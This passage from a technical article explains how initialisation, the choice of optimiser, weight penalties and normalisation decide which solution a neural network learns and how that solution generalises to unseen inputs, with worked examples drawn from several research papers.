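For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so when α is large, the sum is nearly proportional to the squared L2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, so the sum becomes nearly proportional to the L1 norm as α shrinks. In the two-weight example, the formula gives these solutions.

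| Starting value α | Weights reached | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.199 |
| 0.3 | (0.158, 0.421) | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.007 |
| towards 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |

All of these models output zero on every input before training and the correct value on the training example afterwards. Their predictions for (1, 0) differ only because the hidden numbers aᵢ and bᵢ started at different sizes.

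Starting near zero helps when the correct rule uses few of the inputs. If the rule depends on r of the d inputs, and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the minimum-L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise well to data from the same distribution, while the minimum-L2 solution needs on the order of d. But starting near zero also makes training slow, because the gradient is zero when all the aᵢ and bᵢ are zero. For some problems, α must be exponentially small before the solution is close to the minimum-L1 one. With three or more layers, α can be much larger. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting scale that still generalises, and they found that the standard settings for nonlinear networks lie near the edge of the large-scale regime.

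The relative sizes of the starting values also matter unless the overall scale is small. Suppose a₁ and b₁ start twice as large as a₂ and b₂. In the large-scale limit, the two-weight solution moves from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.25), because the square of the first weight now counts only a quarter as much in the norm. In the small-scale limit, the solution remains (0, 0.5).

Gradient descent on an ordinary linear model finds the solution whose parameters are closest to their starting values. Woodworth and colleagues show that the same rule predicts the solution here when α is very large or very small, but not in between. The implicit bias also differs from an L2 penalty on the trainable parameters. Gradient descent from a very small initialisation leads to the minimum-L1 solution at any depth of two or more layers, whereas an explicit L2 penalty favours a different measure of size at each depth.

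Widening a network can have the same effect as increasing the scale of its initialisation. In a model that multiplies two matrices, adding hidden units between them can push training into the large-initialisation regime, even if the model's initial outputs shrink towards zero. Two networks with similarly small initial outputs can therefore have different implicit biases.

### The choice of optimiser

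Most developers of large networks use an alternative to plain gradient descent. The most common, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. This makes the steps for different weights similar in size, so Adam often resembles sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, adjusts the gradient's singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along certain perpendicular directions. In its exact form, it sets every non-zero singular value to 1.

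Gradient descent, sign descent and exact Muon are all forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given size. Gradient descent measures the step in the L2 norm, sign descent in the L∞ norm, and Muon in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, in linear classification, steepest descent maximises the margin in its own norm. For the training input (1, 2) with label +1, sign descent therefore leads to weights in the direction (1, 1). With these weights, the new input (3, −2) gets the label +1, while with the weights from gradient descent started at zero it gets −1.

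Gronich and Vardi extended these results in 2026 to homogeneous networks whose output varies smoothly with the weights. They proved that Adam and sign descent with momentum approach stationary points of the L∞ margin problem, and that Muon does the same for a margin based on the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The proofs assume that the step size shrinks fast enough and that the direction of the weights converges. They also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish even from odd digits in 2,048 images. Gradient descent achieved the largest L2 margin, sign descent and Adam the largest L∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin.

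Whether such differences improve accuracy depends on the data. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, compared optimisers on a linear classifier with many classes, each a cloud of points around its own mean. When the means vary equally in all directions, the best weights for each class point towards its mean. Row normalisation, which rescales the update to each class's weights separately, finds these directions almost exactly. Adam finds only the signs of the mean's coordinates, which puts its weights about 37 degrees off on average, and Muon also distorts the directions. Both are less accurate than row normalisation on new points from the same clouds.

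The order can reverse when the data vary much more along some coordinate axes than others. Kim and colleagues describe such a case, in which Adam does better than row normalisation, and prove that applying the same random rotation to the class means and the test noise restores the original order. The rotation changes only how the data line up with the axes along which Adam takes its steps. Like the choice of units in the two-weight example, the choice of coordinates for the data affects which solution generalises.

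### When Adam and Muon lose their norms

Later work in 2026 found that the norms attributed to Muon and Adam depend on details that developers rarely consider. The theorems for Muon assume that it sets the singular values of its update to exactly 1. In practice, Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to bring the singular values near 1.

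*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that in linear classification this version of Muon eventually maximises the margin in the Frobenius norm, the L2 norm of all the matrix entries. On separable data the gradient shrinks towards zero. Once it is far smaller than the constant, dividing by the sum is nearly the same as dividing by the constant alone. The resulting matrix is close to zero, where the polynomial approximately multiplies it by a fixed number, so the update is almost a multiple of the gradient, as in gradient descent.

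They illustrate the difference with one training example, a 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, zeros elsewhere and label +1. The maximum Frobenius margin requires diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while the maximum spectral margin requires equal weights. For a new input with diagonal entries 2 and −3, the 2-to-1 weights give a positive output (4 − 3) and the equal weights give a negative one (2 − 3). Removing the small constant does not restore the spectral solution, since with Muon's usual polynomial the ratio of the weights then lies between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither norm.

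The constant dominates only when the gradient is very small, so a real training run may end before Muon changes its behaviour. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the change came earlier with larger constants. They also found that applying a simpler polynomial an increasing number of times during training preserves the spectral result. Their analysis covers linear classifiers that use all the training data at every step, and they leave open whether large networks behave the same way.

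For Adam, the favoured norm depends on how the step size changes over time. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) considered homogeneous networks of degree L with step sizes proportional to tᵃ, where t is the training time.

- If a is below 1/L − 1, the step size shrinks quickly and their earlier L∞ result holds for smooth networks.
- If a is between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2, the L∞ result holds if the gradient settles on a direction in which no entry is zero.
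- If a is above 1/L − 1/2, no fixed margin describes the result for deep linear networks. For networks with more than two layers, this range includes a constant step size.

In the last case, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than old ones fade from Adam's running average, so gradients from early in training continue to determine the relative sizes of the numbers Adam divides by. Training comes to resemble gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight that depends on the starting weights. It then approaches a stationary point of an L2 margin problem whose weighting differs from run to run. Gronich and Vardi proved that for deep linear networks with an exponential loss, no non-constant convex function of the weights can replace the norm in the margin problem for all datasets and all runs, which rules out every squared norm.

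Their experiments on three-layer ReLU networks agreed with the theory. Step sizes that shrank quickly gave the largest L∞ margins, while constant or nearly constant ones gave small, decreasing margins. Adam also has a small constant in its denominator, which the theory sets to zero. With the usual value of 10⁻⁸, some L∞ margins fell late in training while the L2 margins rose, but the order of the L∞ margins stayed the same until the end. The step-size schedule therefore still affected which solution Adam reached within these runs.

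Batch size also affects which solution training reaches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained on a few examples at a time, with steps of normalised size. Without momentum, this training can fail to classify even the training data correctly. Adding momentum brings it close to the maximum margin in the optimiser's norm, and a correction for the noise in small batches recovers that margin exactly. On specially constructed data, training on one example at a time without momentum converged to a fundamentally different solution.

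### A problem that no norm describes

All these results leave open the possibility that every combination of model, start and optimiser has some norm of its own, even if nobody has found it. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled this out with a very small example. The task is to complete a 2×2 matrix from three known entries:

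| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | z (unknown) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The known entries are the training data, and z stands for a new input. The model is a product of two or more matrices, which is a linear network with several layers. Any value of z fits the data, but z = 0 gives the smallest L1, Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms (the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values). According to a 2017 conjecture, gradient descent on such products, starting from very small weights, leads to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

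The argument against it uses the determinant, the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. For a matrix that fits the data exactly, the determinant is z × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and the starting weights are balanced between the layers, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign. A sign change would require a singular value to pass through zero, but a singular value's rate of change shrinks at least in proportion to its size, so it never reaches zero.

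If the determinant is positive at the start, it must remain positive while the known entries approach 1, 1 and 0. Let e be the model's current value of the entry that should be 0. A positive determinant means that z × e is larger than the product of the other two entries, which is approaching 1. As e shrinks towards zero, the absolute value of z must therefore grow without bound. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the absolute value of z is at least 5 when the loss is 0.01, at least 68 when it is 0.0001 and at least 700 when it is 0.000001.

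As the unknown entry z grows without limit, so does every norm of the matrix. Razin and Cohen show that for common random initialisations the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the initial weights are. They prove that the loss reaches zero for two layers initialised at a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments with other depths and initialisations, z grows as the loss falls.

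As the norms grow, the matrix becomes simpler in that it approaches rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. With z = 10 and the other entries exactly right, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. As z increases, the larger one grows and the smaller one approaches zero. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that a preference for low rank may describe these networks better than a preference for small norms.

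The effect does not depend on the known entry being exactly zero. If it is 0.01 and the determinant again starts positive, fitting the data forces z to at least 100, while the solutions that minimise the norms named above all have z between −0.01 and 0.01. At z = 100 the matrix has rank one. The three known entries are compatible with a missing entry of either 100 or 0. If the true matrix has rank one, the missing entry is 100 and a preference for low rank predicts it much better than a preference for a small norm, whereas if the missing entry is 0, the preference for a small norm gives the much better prediction.

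The favoured norm, where there is one, depends on the model, the starting weights and the optimiser. In the two-weight example, changing only the starting weights and the update rule produced outputs on (1, 0) ranging from 0 to 0.5, while the output on the training input stayed correct. Those choices used no information about the correct output on (1, 0).

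## What penalising weights does to the learned function

A norm measures the size of a network's parameters, but generalisation depends on the function those parameters compute. In the two-weight example, each setting of the weights gave a different function, so this distinction did not matter. In a network with several layers, many settings with different norms can compute the same function. A penalty then favours the lowest-norm setting for each function, and the choice between functions depends on the norms of those settings.

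### One unit with many weight settings

A ReLU with one input computes a·max(0, w·x), where w is its incoming weight and a its outgoing weight. With (a, w) = (8, 2) or (4, 4), it outputs 16x for positive x and zero otherwise, but the squared L2 norms of these weights are 68 and 32 respectively. We can multiply w by any positive number and divide a by the same number without changing any output.

An L2 penalty favours the cheapest of these settings. Since (|a| − |w|)² is never negative,

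(a² + w²)/2 ≥ |a·w|,

with equality when |a| = |w|. Here the product is 16, so the smallest possible squared norm is 32. In a network with one hidden layer, the same argument applies to each unit separately, with the length of the incoming weight vector in place of |w|. At its minimum, an L2 penalty on all the weights therefore equals an L1 penalty on the products |a·w|. Although L2 penalties on a linear model rarely set weights to exactly zero, on this network they can switch off whole units.

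An L1 penalty on the weights themselves goes further than L2 by favouring fewer units, because |a| + |w| is at least 2√|a·w|. Suppose a network can use either one unit whose weights multiply to 2 or two units whose weights each multiply to 1. The smallest possible L2 penalty (half the squared norm) is 2 in both cases, but the smallest L1 penalty is about 2.8 for the single unit and 4 for the pair.

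### The cost of a function

In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) measure a function by half the smallest squared weight norm with which a network of any width can compute it, or approximate it arbitrarily well. Fitting data with an L2 penalty on the weights is then the same as fitting it with a penalty on this measure. Slightly more hidden units than training examples are enough for this to hold.

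For networks with one input and one hidden layer, the cost has an exact formula. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, so the unit adds one kink to the function. The slope changes there by |a·w|, which is also the unit's cost. Adding up the kinks gives the total change in slope, ∫|f″|, also called the total curvature. The full formula is

cost(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

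where the second term involves the slopes at the far left and far right. The second term matters mainly for functions that are nearly straight. The line f(x) = x has no kinks, but a network has to build it from two units, max(0, x) − max(0, −x), at a cost of 2. The formula assumes that the penalty leaves out the biases, which set the positions of the kinks.

Whether the lowest-penalty fit generalises depends on the rule behind the data. Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the rule is y = |x|, the lowest-penalty fit is |x| itself, with a penalty of 2, so it is correct for every input. If the rule is y = x², a result for convex data in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch, 2023) shows that every lowest-penalty fit continues as a straight line of slope 3 to the right of x = 1. At x = 10 it outputs 28 instead of 100. Following the parabola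 from x = 2 to x = 10 would raise the penalty from 6 to at least 23, so the penalty favours the wrong extrapolation.

The penalty can also be the same for many functions. Park and colleagues consider functions that must equal |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1 but can take any values inside it. The slope has to rise from −1 to 1, so the penalty is at least 2, and every convex function that fills the gap attains this minimum.

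| Function between −1 and 1 | Output at 0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 0 | 2 |
| (x² + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight lines meeting at (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 4 |
| Straight lines meeting at (0, −1) | −1 | 6 |

Penalising the norm rules out the last two functions but leaves the first three tied. Such ties also occur in trained networks. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units and a very weak penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost but computed visibly different functions between the points.

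As before, the solution depends on whether the biases are penalised. Park and colleagues cite a result that penalising the biases as well as the weights multiplies each slope change's contribution to the penalty by √(1 + x²), where x is its position. Kinks far from zero are then penalised more, and |x|, which outputs 0 at zero, is the only way to fill the gap with the smallest penalty. Penalising the biases therefore makes the prediction unique but gives no reason to expect it to be correct.

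Park and colleagues also proved that the penalised minimisers approach a minimum-cost fit even in regions without training data. Their theorem requires the network's width and the number of examples to grow while the penalty shrinks sufficiently slowly. It applies only to minimisers of the penalised loss, which training is not guaranteed to find.

### Several inputs and the R-norm

For networks with several inputs, *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) characterises the corresponding penalty, now known as the R-norm. The R-norm of a function is the smallest total of the products |a|·‖w‖ among all networks with one hidden layer, including infinitely wide ones, that compute it. Biases are not penalised, and neither is one added linear function, so the extra term for straight lines disappears.

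A function that varies in only one direction has the form φ(v·x), where v is a unit vector, and its R-norm is the total curvature of φ. Ongie and colleagues show that a round bump, which varies in several directions, has an R-norm of about 1/ε when its height is fixed and its radius ε is small. With two or more inputs, a typical piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has an infinite R-norm, so no network with one hidden layer can represent it with a bounded norm, however wide the network is.

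The weight norm needed to represent a function also depends on the network's depth. Ongie and colleagues give a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a small norm, but that no network with one hidden layer can represent with a finite norm. Adding a layer can therefore change which functions L2 regularisation favours, even if the data and the penalty stay the same.

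### Parity

Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, showed that the fit with the smallest R-norm can depend on more than one input direction even when a function of a single direction fits all the data. The R-norm had seemed promising for rules that depend on only a few directions, because the other directions add nothing to such a rule's R-norm, so minimising it might be expected to produce a fit that ignores them.

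In the parity example, each of the d inputs is either 1 or −1, and the correct output is their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The sum of the inputs determines the number of −1s, so parity depends on a single direction in input space. A zigzag function of the sum, which switches between 1 and −1 each time the sum changes by 2, fits all 2^d possible inputs.

The zigzag incurs a large penalty because it changes direction so often. Measured along a unit vector, the possible sums span a distance of 2√d, and the function has to swing d times within that distance. Its slope is √d in absolute value, and each of the d − 1 turns changes the slope by 2√d. The penalty is therefore 2√d(d − 1), which is 1,980 for d = 100.

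No other single direction avoids this problem. The direction must give every input a non-zero weight, because changing any one input changes the parity. Flipping the inputs one at a time, so that each flip increases v·x, changes the sign of the correct output at each of the d steps but increases v·x by at most 2√d in total. Ardeshir and colleagues use this argument to prove that any function of one direction whose error on every input is at most 1/2 has an R-norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2).

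Combining many directions gives a smaller penalty. For even d, let w be any vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. The inputs with w·x = 0 agree with w in exactly half their entries, so they all have the same parity. A narrow bump along w can therefore give the right output on these inputs and zero on all others, with a penalty of only order √d. For every input, w·x = 0 holds for the same share of the possible vectors w, roughly 0.8/√d. Averaging the bumps over all possible w and dividing by this share gives the correct parity everywhere.

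The average of bumps has a weight penalty on the order of d, and Ardeshir and colleagues prove that no fit has a penalty of lower order. For d = 100, its penalty is at most about 503, roughly a quarter of the zigzag's. Both functions are correct on every input made of 1s and −1s, but they differ elsewhere. When all 100 inputs are zero, the zigzag outputs 1 and the average of bumps outputs 0. Ardeshir and colleagues also prove a similar gap for a family of cosine functions that vary along one direction, so the effect is not limited to parity.

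When the training set contains only some of the possible inputs, the preference for cheap functions also affects accuracy. Suppose the training inputs are n independent draws, with every combination of 1s and −1s equally likely. Ardeshir and colleagues compare two costs:

- With probability at least one half, some function fits all n examples with an R-norm of at most 4n√(ln d)/d, provided that n is at most a small constant times d².
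- Any function whose root-mean-square error over all inputs is at most 1 − α has an R-norm of at least αd/8.

If n is much smaller than d²/√(log d), the first cost is lower than the second for any fixed α. The minimum-norm solution then fits the training examples, but its error on new inputs is close to 1, the same as that of a model that always outputs zero. A learner that considers only parities of subsets of the inputs can identify the correct one from a number of examples proportional to d. Ardeshir and colleagues also prove that on the order of d³ examples are enough for minimum-norm solutions to generalise well, after their outputs are limited to between −1 and 1. The number these solutions need is between roughly d²/√(log d) and d³.

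All of these errors are averages over new inputs from the training distribution, so the minimum-norm solution needs far more data than the best learner even without distribution shift.

### Normalisation layers

So far, shrinking one weight without changing the function meant enlarging another. In many modern networks, weights can shrink without others growing. Batch normalisation, for instance, takes a unit's values on a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit produces 1, 2 and 6 on three examples, shrinking its incoming weights tenfold gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. After normalisation both sets are the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

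The weights before a normalisation layer are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so an L2 penalty can fall almost to zero without changing the function. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that the penalty has no regularising effect in this setting and instead changes the effective learning rate, which measures how far each training step turns the weight vector.

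The size of this change follows from scale invariance. If we halve the weights, the gradient doubles, because the same absolute change in a weight now has twice the effect. Each step of gradient descent becomes twice as long and acts on a vector half as long, so it turns the vector about four times as far. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the ordinary learning rate. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high by keeping ‖w‖ small.

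In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether this accounts for the benefits of weight decay. They trained a ResNet-32, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, weight decay raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Most of the gain came from applying decay to the layers with batch normalisation, where it cannot restrict the function. Applying it to the final layer, the only one without normalisation, made little apparent difference.

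They then trained a network without weight decay, but after every epoch (a pass through the training data) they rescaled each normalised layer to the norm it had in the run with decay. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, but together they closed almost all of the accuracy gap between the two runs. Adding weight decay to the final layer closed the rest. This is strong evidence that, in these networks, weight decay helped mainly by keeping the effective learning rate high.

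Model merging combines the weights of trained networks. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that in networks with normalisation, stronger weight decay increased the accuracy gained by merging, much as a higher learning rate did. A plain network without normalisation showed no such trend.

Scale invariance also makes norms unreliable for comparing trained networks. The path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route through a network, is the same for (8, 2) and (4, 4), so it avoids the problem for a single ReLU. But Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that it still varied widely between networks with similar accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on clothing images, using training sets of different sizes. On the smallest sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with one optimiser and about 0.1 with Adam at the same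 learning rate. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000. These changes barely affected the test error.

Zhang and Louis suggest that scale invariance may be one cause. They prove that, for scale-invariant networks, a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay makes the same predictions at every step as a corresponding run with a growing learning rate and a changing decay. The weight norms of the two networks can still differ by orders of magnitude.

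Shrinking scale-invariant weights too far can also disrupt training. When the weights shrink by a factor of ten, the curvature of the loss with respect to them rises a hundredfold, so a step size that was safe can become too large. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) observed sudden jumps in training loss as they increased weight decay, both in a ResNet-50 and in a 187-million-parameter transformer. Small networks trained on handwritten digits showed such jumps only with normalisation.

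### A change in the course of training

Weight decay can affect training even in networks that are not scale-invariant. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value in every run later in training. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, so their penalised losses were equal too. Their test errors still differed, and only the runs with large initial learning rates reached the lowest errors.

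Training can keep lowering the classification loss by enlarging the weights. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, weight decay stops this growth and, together with a large learning rate, keeps the loss above zero, so the gradients continue to vary from one small batch of examples to the next. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs change less when the weights change slightly.

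Experiments support parts of this account. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, runs with similar products of learning rate and decay strength had similar test errors, which were lowest at a product of about 0.005. Networks trained with larger products were also less sensitive to changes in their weights. But above the best product, test error rose even though sensitivity kept falling.

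Weight decay helps in another way when language models train on each text only about once. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and found almost no gap between training and test loss even without decay, so there was little overfitting for a penalty to prevent. Decay still lowered the final training loss. When they removed decay and adjusted the learning rate to match the effective rate of the run with decay, the whole loss curve matched too. This worked with 32-bit numbers, but in the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, the runs without decay diverged.

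D'Angelo and colleagues write that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in their abstract, but "seldom" in their conclusion. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because they did not test very large models, and a fixed L2 penalty directly reduced the error in the noisy linear regression described earlier.

### Lower rank

Weight decay can also change the structure of the weight matrices. When a network multiplies two matrices without a nonlinearity in between, the balancing argument for (8, 2) and (4, 4) applies to their singular values. Among all pairs of matrices with the same product, the smallest sum of squared norms is twice the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. An L2 penalty on the two matrices therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the singular values of their product, which tends to lower the product's rank by setting some singular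 values to zero. In transformers, the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each position attends to the others, often form such a product.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured a similar effect in single weight matrices using effective rank, which is the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Four equal singular values have an entropy of 1.39, and the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.79. Yunis divides the result by the number of singular values to compare matrices of different sizes. Multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, so the measure depends on the relative sizes of the singular values and not on the matrix's norm.

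Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices in networks trained for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. A decay step alone cannot do this, because it shrinks all singular values by the same factor. Yunis suggests that the training loss maintains the largest singular values, which matter most for the network's output, while decay shrinks the others. In a separate test, performance stayed close to that of the full network when the smaller half of the singular values was removed from every matrix except the last layer's.

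The link between lower rank and better generalisation is much less certain. Yunis found that moderate weight decay could improve validation results, and that lower rank correlated very roughly with a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Too much decay made the weights collapse and performance fail. Networks trained on random labels had higher rank than networks trained on the true ones, but this shows only that rank reflects structure in the data. None of these comparisons separates the effect of rank from the other effects of weight decay.

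A norm penalty can even select a matrix of higher rank than necessary. In the matrix-completion problem with known entries 1, 1 and 0.01, a vanishing L2 penalty on two factor matrices selects the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. That completion has a missing entry of 0.01 and rank two, whereas an entry of 100 would give rank one.

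## Inputs that training never varied

In the matrix-completion problem, the training data left out one entry. In many other training sets, the gap is instead an input feature that has the same value in every example or always changes together with another feature. The data then do not determine how the output should depend on that feature, so the norm being minimised determines this. Larger inputs, such as bigger graphs, often contain patterns that never occurred in training, but the problem also arises when the input size stays fixed.

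### A frozen input

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ can each be 1 or −1, and the correct output is their product x₁x₂. In every training example, x₂ = 1. Let the model output a·x₁ + c·x₁x₂. During training, x₁x₂ equals x₁, so the model fits the data exactly when a + c = 1. When x₂ = −1, the model outputs (a − c)x₁, while the correct output is −x₁.

| Solution | a | c | Output when x₂ = −1 | Squared error |
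|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum L2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum L1 | any split of 1 into non-negative parts | | from −x₁ to x₁ | 0 to 4 |
| Lowest degree | 1 | 0 | x₁ | 4 |
| Correct | 0 | 1 | −x₁ | 0 |

The L2 norm is smallest for an even split, which makes the model output zero whenever x₂ = −1. The L1 norm is 1 for every non-negative split, including the correct one, so minimising it does not distinguish between them. The degree of a function is the largest number of different inputs multiplied together in any one term. The lowest-degree fit is x₁, which has the wrong sign on every new input. If the correct rule were "output x₁", the same fit would always be right.

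### The lowest-degree preference

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* that some networks prefer the lowest-degree fit. Every function of inputs that are 1 or −1 is a unique weighted sum of products of different inputs. To compare two fits, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients of the highest-degree terms, and the fit with the smaller sum counts as lower-degree. If the sums are equal, they compare the terms one degree lower, and so on. Exactly one interpolating solution is the lowest-degree fit by this measure.

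One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, where 1 means yes and −1 means no. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training, the lowest-degree fit is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. It is correct on all the training inputs, but when voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it outputs 1 (yes) although the majority voted no.

Their main theorem concerns random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer where the incoming weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the outgoing weights. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the minimum-L2 solution for the outgoing weights. They prove that if the target depends on a bounded number of inputs, this solution approaches the lowest-degree fit as first the number of hidden units and then the number of inputs d grows.

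The reason is that hidden units contain much less of the higher-degree terms. Take units that compute (1 + z)², where z is a random bias plus the weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights and bias have variance 1/d. Expanding the square gives x₁ the coefficient 2w₁(1 + bias) and x₁x₂ the coefficient 2w₁w₂. The average squares of these coefficients are 4(d + 1)/d² and 4/d². With infinitely many units, representing a·x₁ + c·x₁x₂ then needs outgoing weights with a squared norm of

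(d²/4) × (a²/(d + 1) + c²).

An L2 norm on the outgoing weights thus penalises c, the coefficient of the product, d + 1 times as heavily as a. In the frozen-input problem, where a + c = 1, the penalty is smallest at c = 1/(d + 2), and the output for x₂ = −1 is then x₁·d/(d + 2). This is 0.5x₁ with two inputs, 0.88x₁ with 15 and 0.98x₁ with 100. Adding irrelevant inputs therefore moves the prediction further from the correct value, −x₁.

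The result also depends on the activation function. With units that compute z² instead, x₁ and x₁x₂ incur the same penalty, so the model outputs 0 when x₂ = −1. With ReLUs, the preference for lower-degree terms is weaker, and a term of degree three is not always favoured over one of degree four. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU model on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ frozen at 1. It replaced the first term with x₂x₃ but split the second equally between x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

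Abbe and colleagues also prove the preference for diagonal linear networks and fully connected two-layer linear networks when the starting weights are very small. The two-layer result also needs the starting outgoing weights to be large enough relative to the other parameters. With a linear target, a model can fit the frozen input's effect only through a constant or through the input itself. An ordinary linear model started at zero splits the effect equally between the two. In the layered networks, the gradient of the output bias is large from the start, while the gradients of the other parameters shrink with the starting weights. The output bias therefore fits the constant first, and the frozen input ends up with almost no influence. If its true coefficient is θ, the prediction is off by 2θ when the input flips.

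### Transformers with missing inputs

For transformers, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers in which every position can attend to every other on functions of 15 inputs. When the target was x₁x₂ and the pair (−1, −1) never occurred in training, the network learned a function close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. That function is correct on the other three pairs but outputs −3 instead of 1 on the missing one.

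Networks did not always learn the lowest-degree fit. When the target was x₁x₂x₃x₄, with x₁ frozen and no other inputs, a transformer almost recovered the correct product, but it returned to the lowest-degree fit when a few irrelevant inputs were added. When each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the information about positions was removed, the result depended on the frozen input's position. For the product of the first two of 16 inputs, the network learned about 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂ when the first was frozen, but almost exactly x₁ when the second was. Ordinary fully connected networks learned a mixture of the low-degree and high-degree fits.

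*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) notes that the evidence for this preference was limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. It proves that transformers can generalise well on low-degree functions, but the proof applies only to an idealised learner that finds low-sharpness solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

The preference for low-degree fits can explain some failures of length generalisation. Suppose the target is the product of k inputs, each 1 or −1, and no training example contains more than r values of −1. A polynomial of degree r can then fit the training data, and Abbe and colleagues prove that the lowest-degree fit has a squared test error larger than C(k − 1, r)², where C is the binomial coefficient. For k = 3 and r = 1, the fit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which outputs −3 instead of 1 on (−1, −1, 1). For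 k = 10 and r = 3, the squared error exceeds 7,056, whereas a model that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1.

The same preference can speed up learning when the training data eventually cover every kind of input. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the product of 30 inputs, starting with examples that had at most one −1 and gradually allowing more. It learned the product, while the same network trained in the ordinary way failed even with 100,000 examples.

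### Adding what the data leave out

To correct the preference, Abbe and colleagues added a penalty based on symmetry. They placed 15 inputs on a ring and used the sum of the products of every three neighbours as the target. The training data left out all inputs whose first three values were −1. On each of these, the lowest-degree fit overshoots the target by 8. These inputs are one eighth of all possible inputs, so the average squared error over all inputs is 64/8 = 8. The trained transformer's error was 8.14.

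The new penalty was the squared difference between the network's outputs before and after a random reordering of the inputs. It reduced the error to 0.95, and the network recovered most of the missing product. According to the paper, the reordering could be any permutation, but only rotations and reflections of the ring leave this target unchanged. Even the correct function would therefore incur some penalty, which may explain part of the remaining error.

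In the two-term frozen-input model, requiring the output to stay the same when x₁ and x₂ are swapped forces a = 0, which gives the correct product. Choosing this requirement takes some knowledge of the rule, as does choosing the weighted penalty in edge counting.

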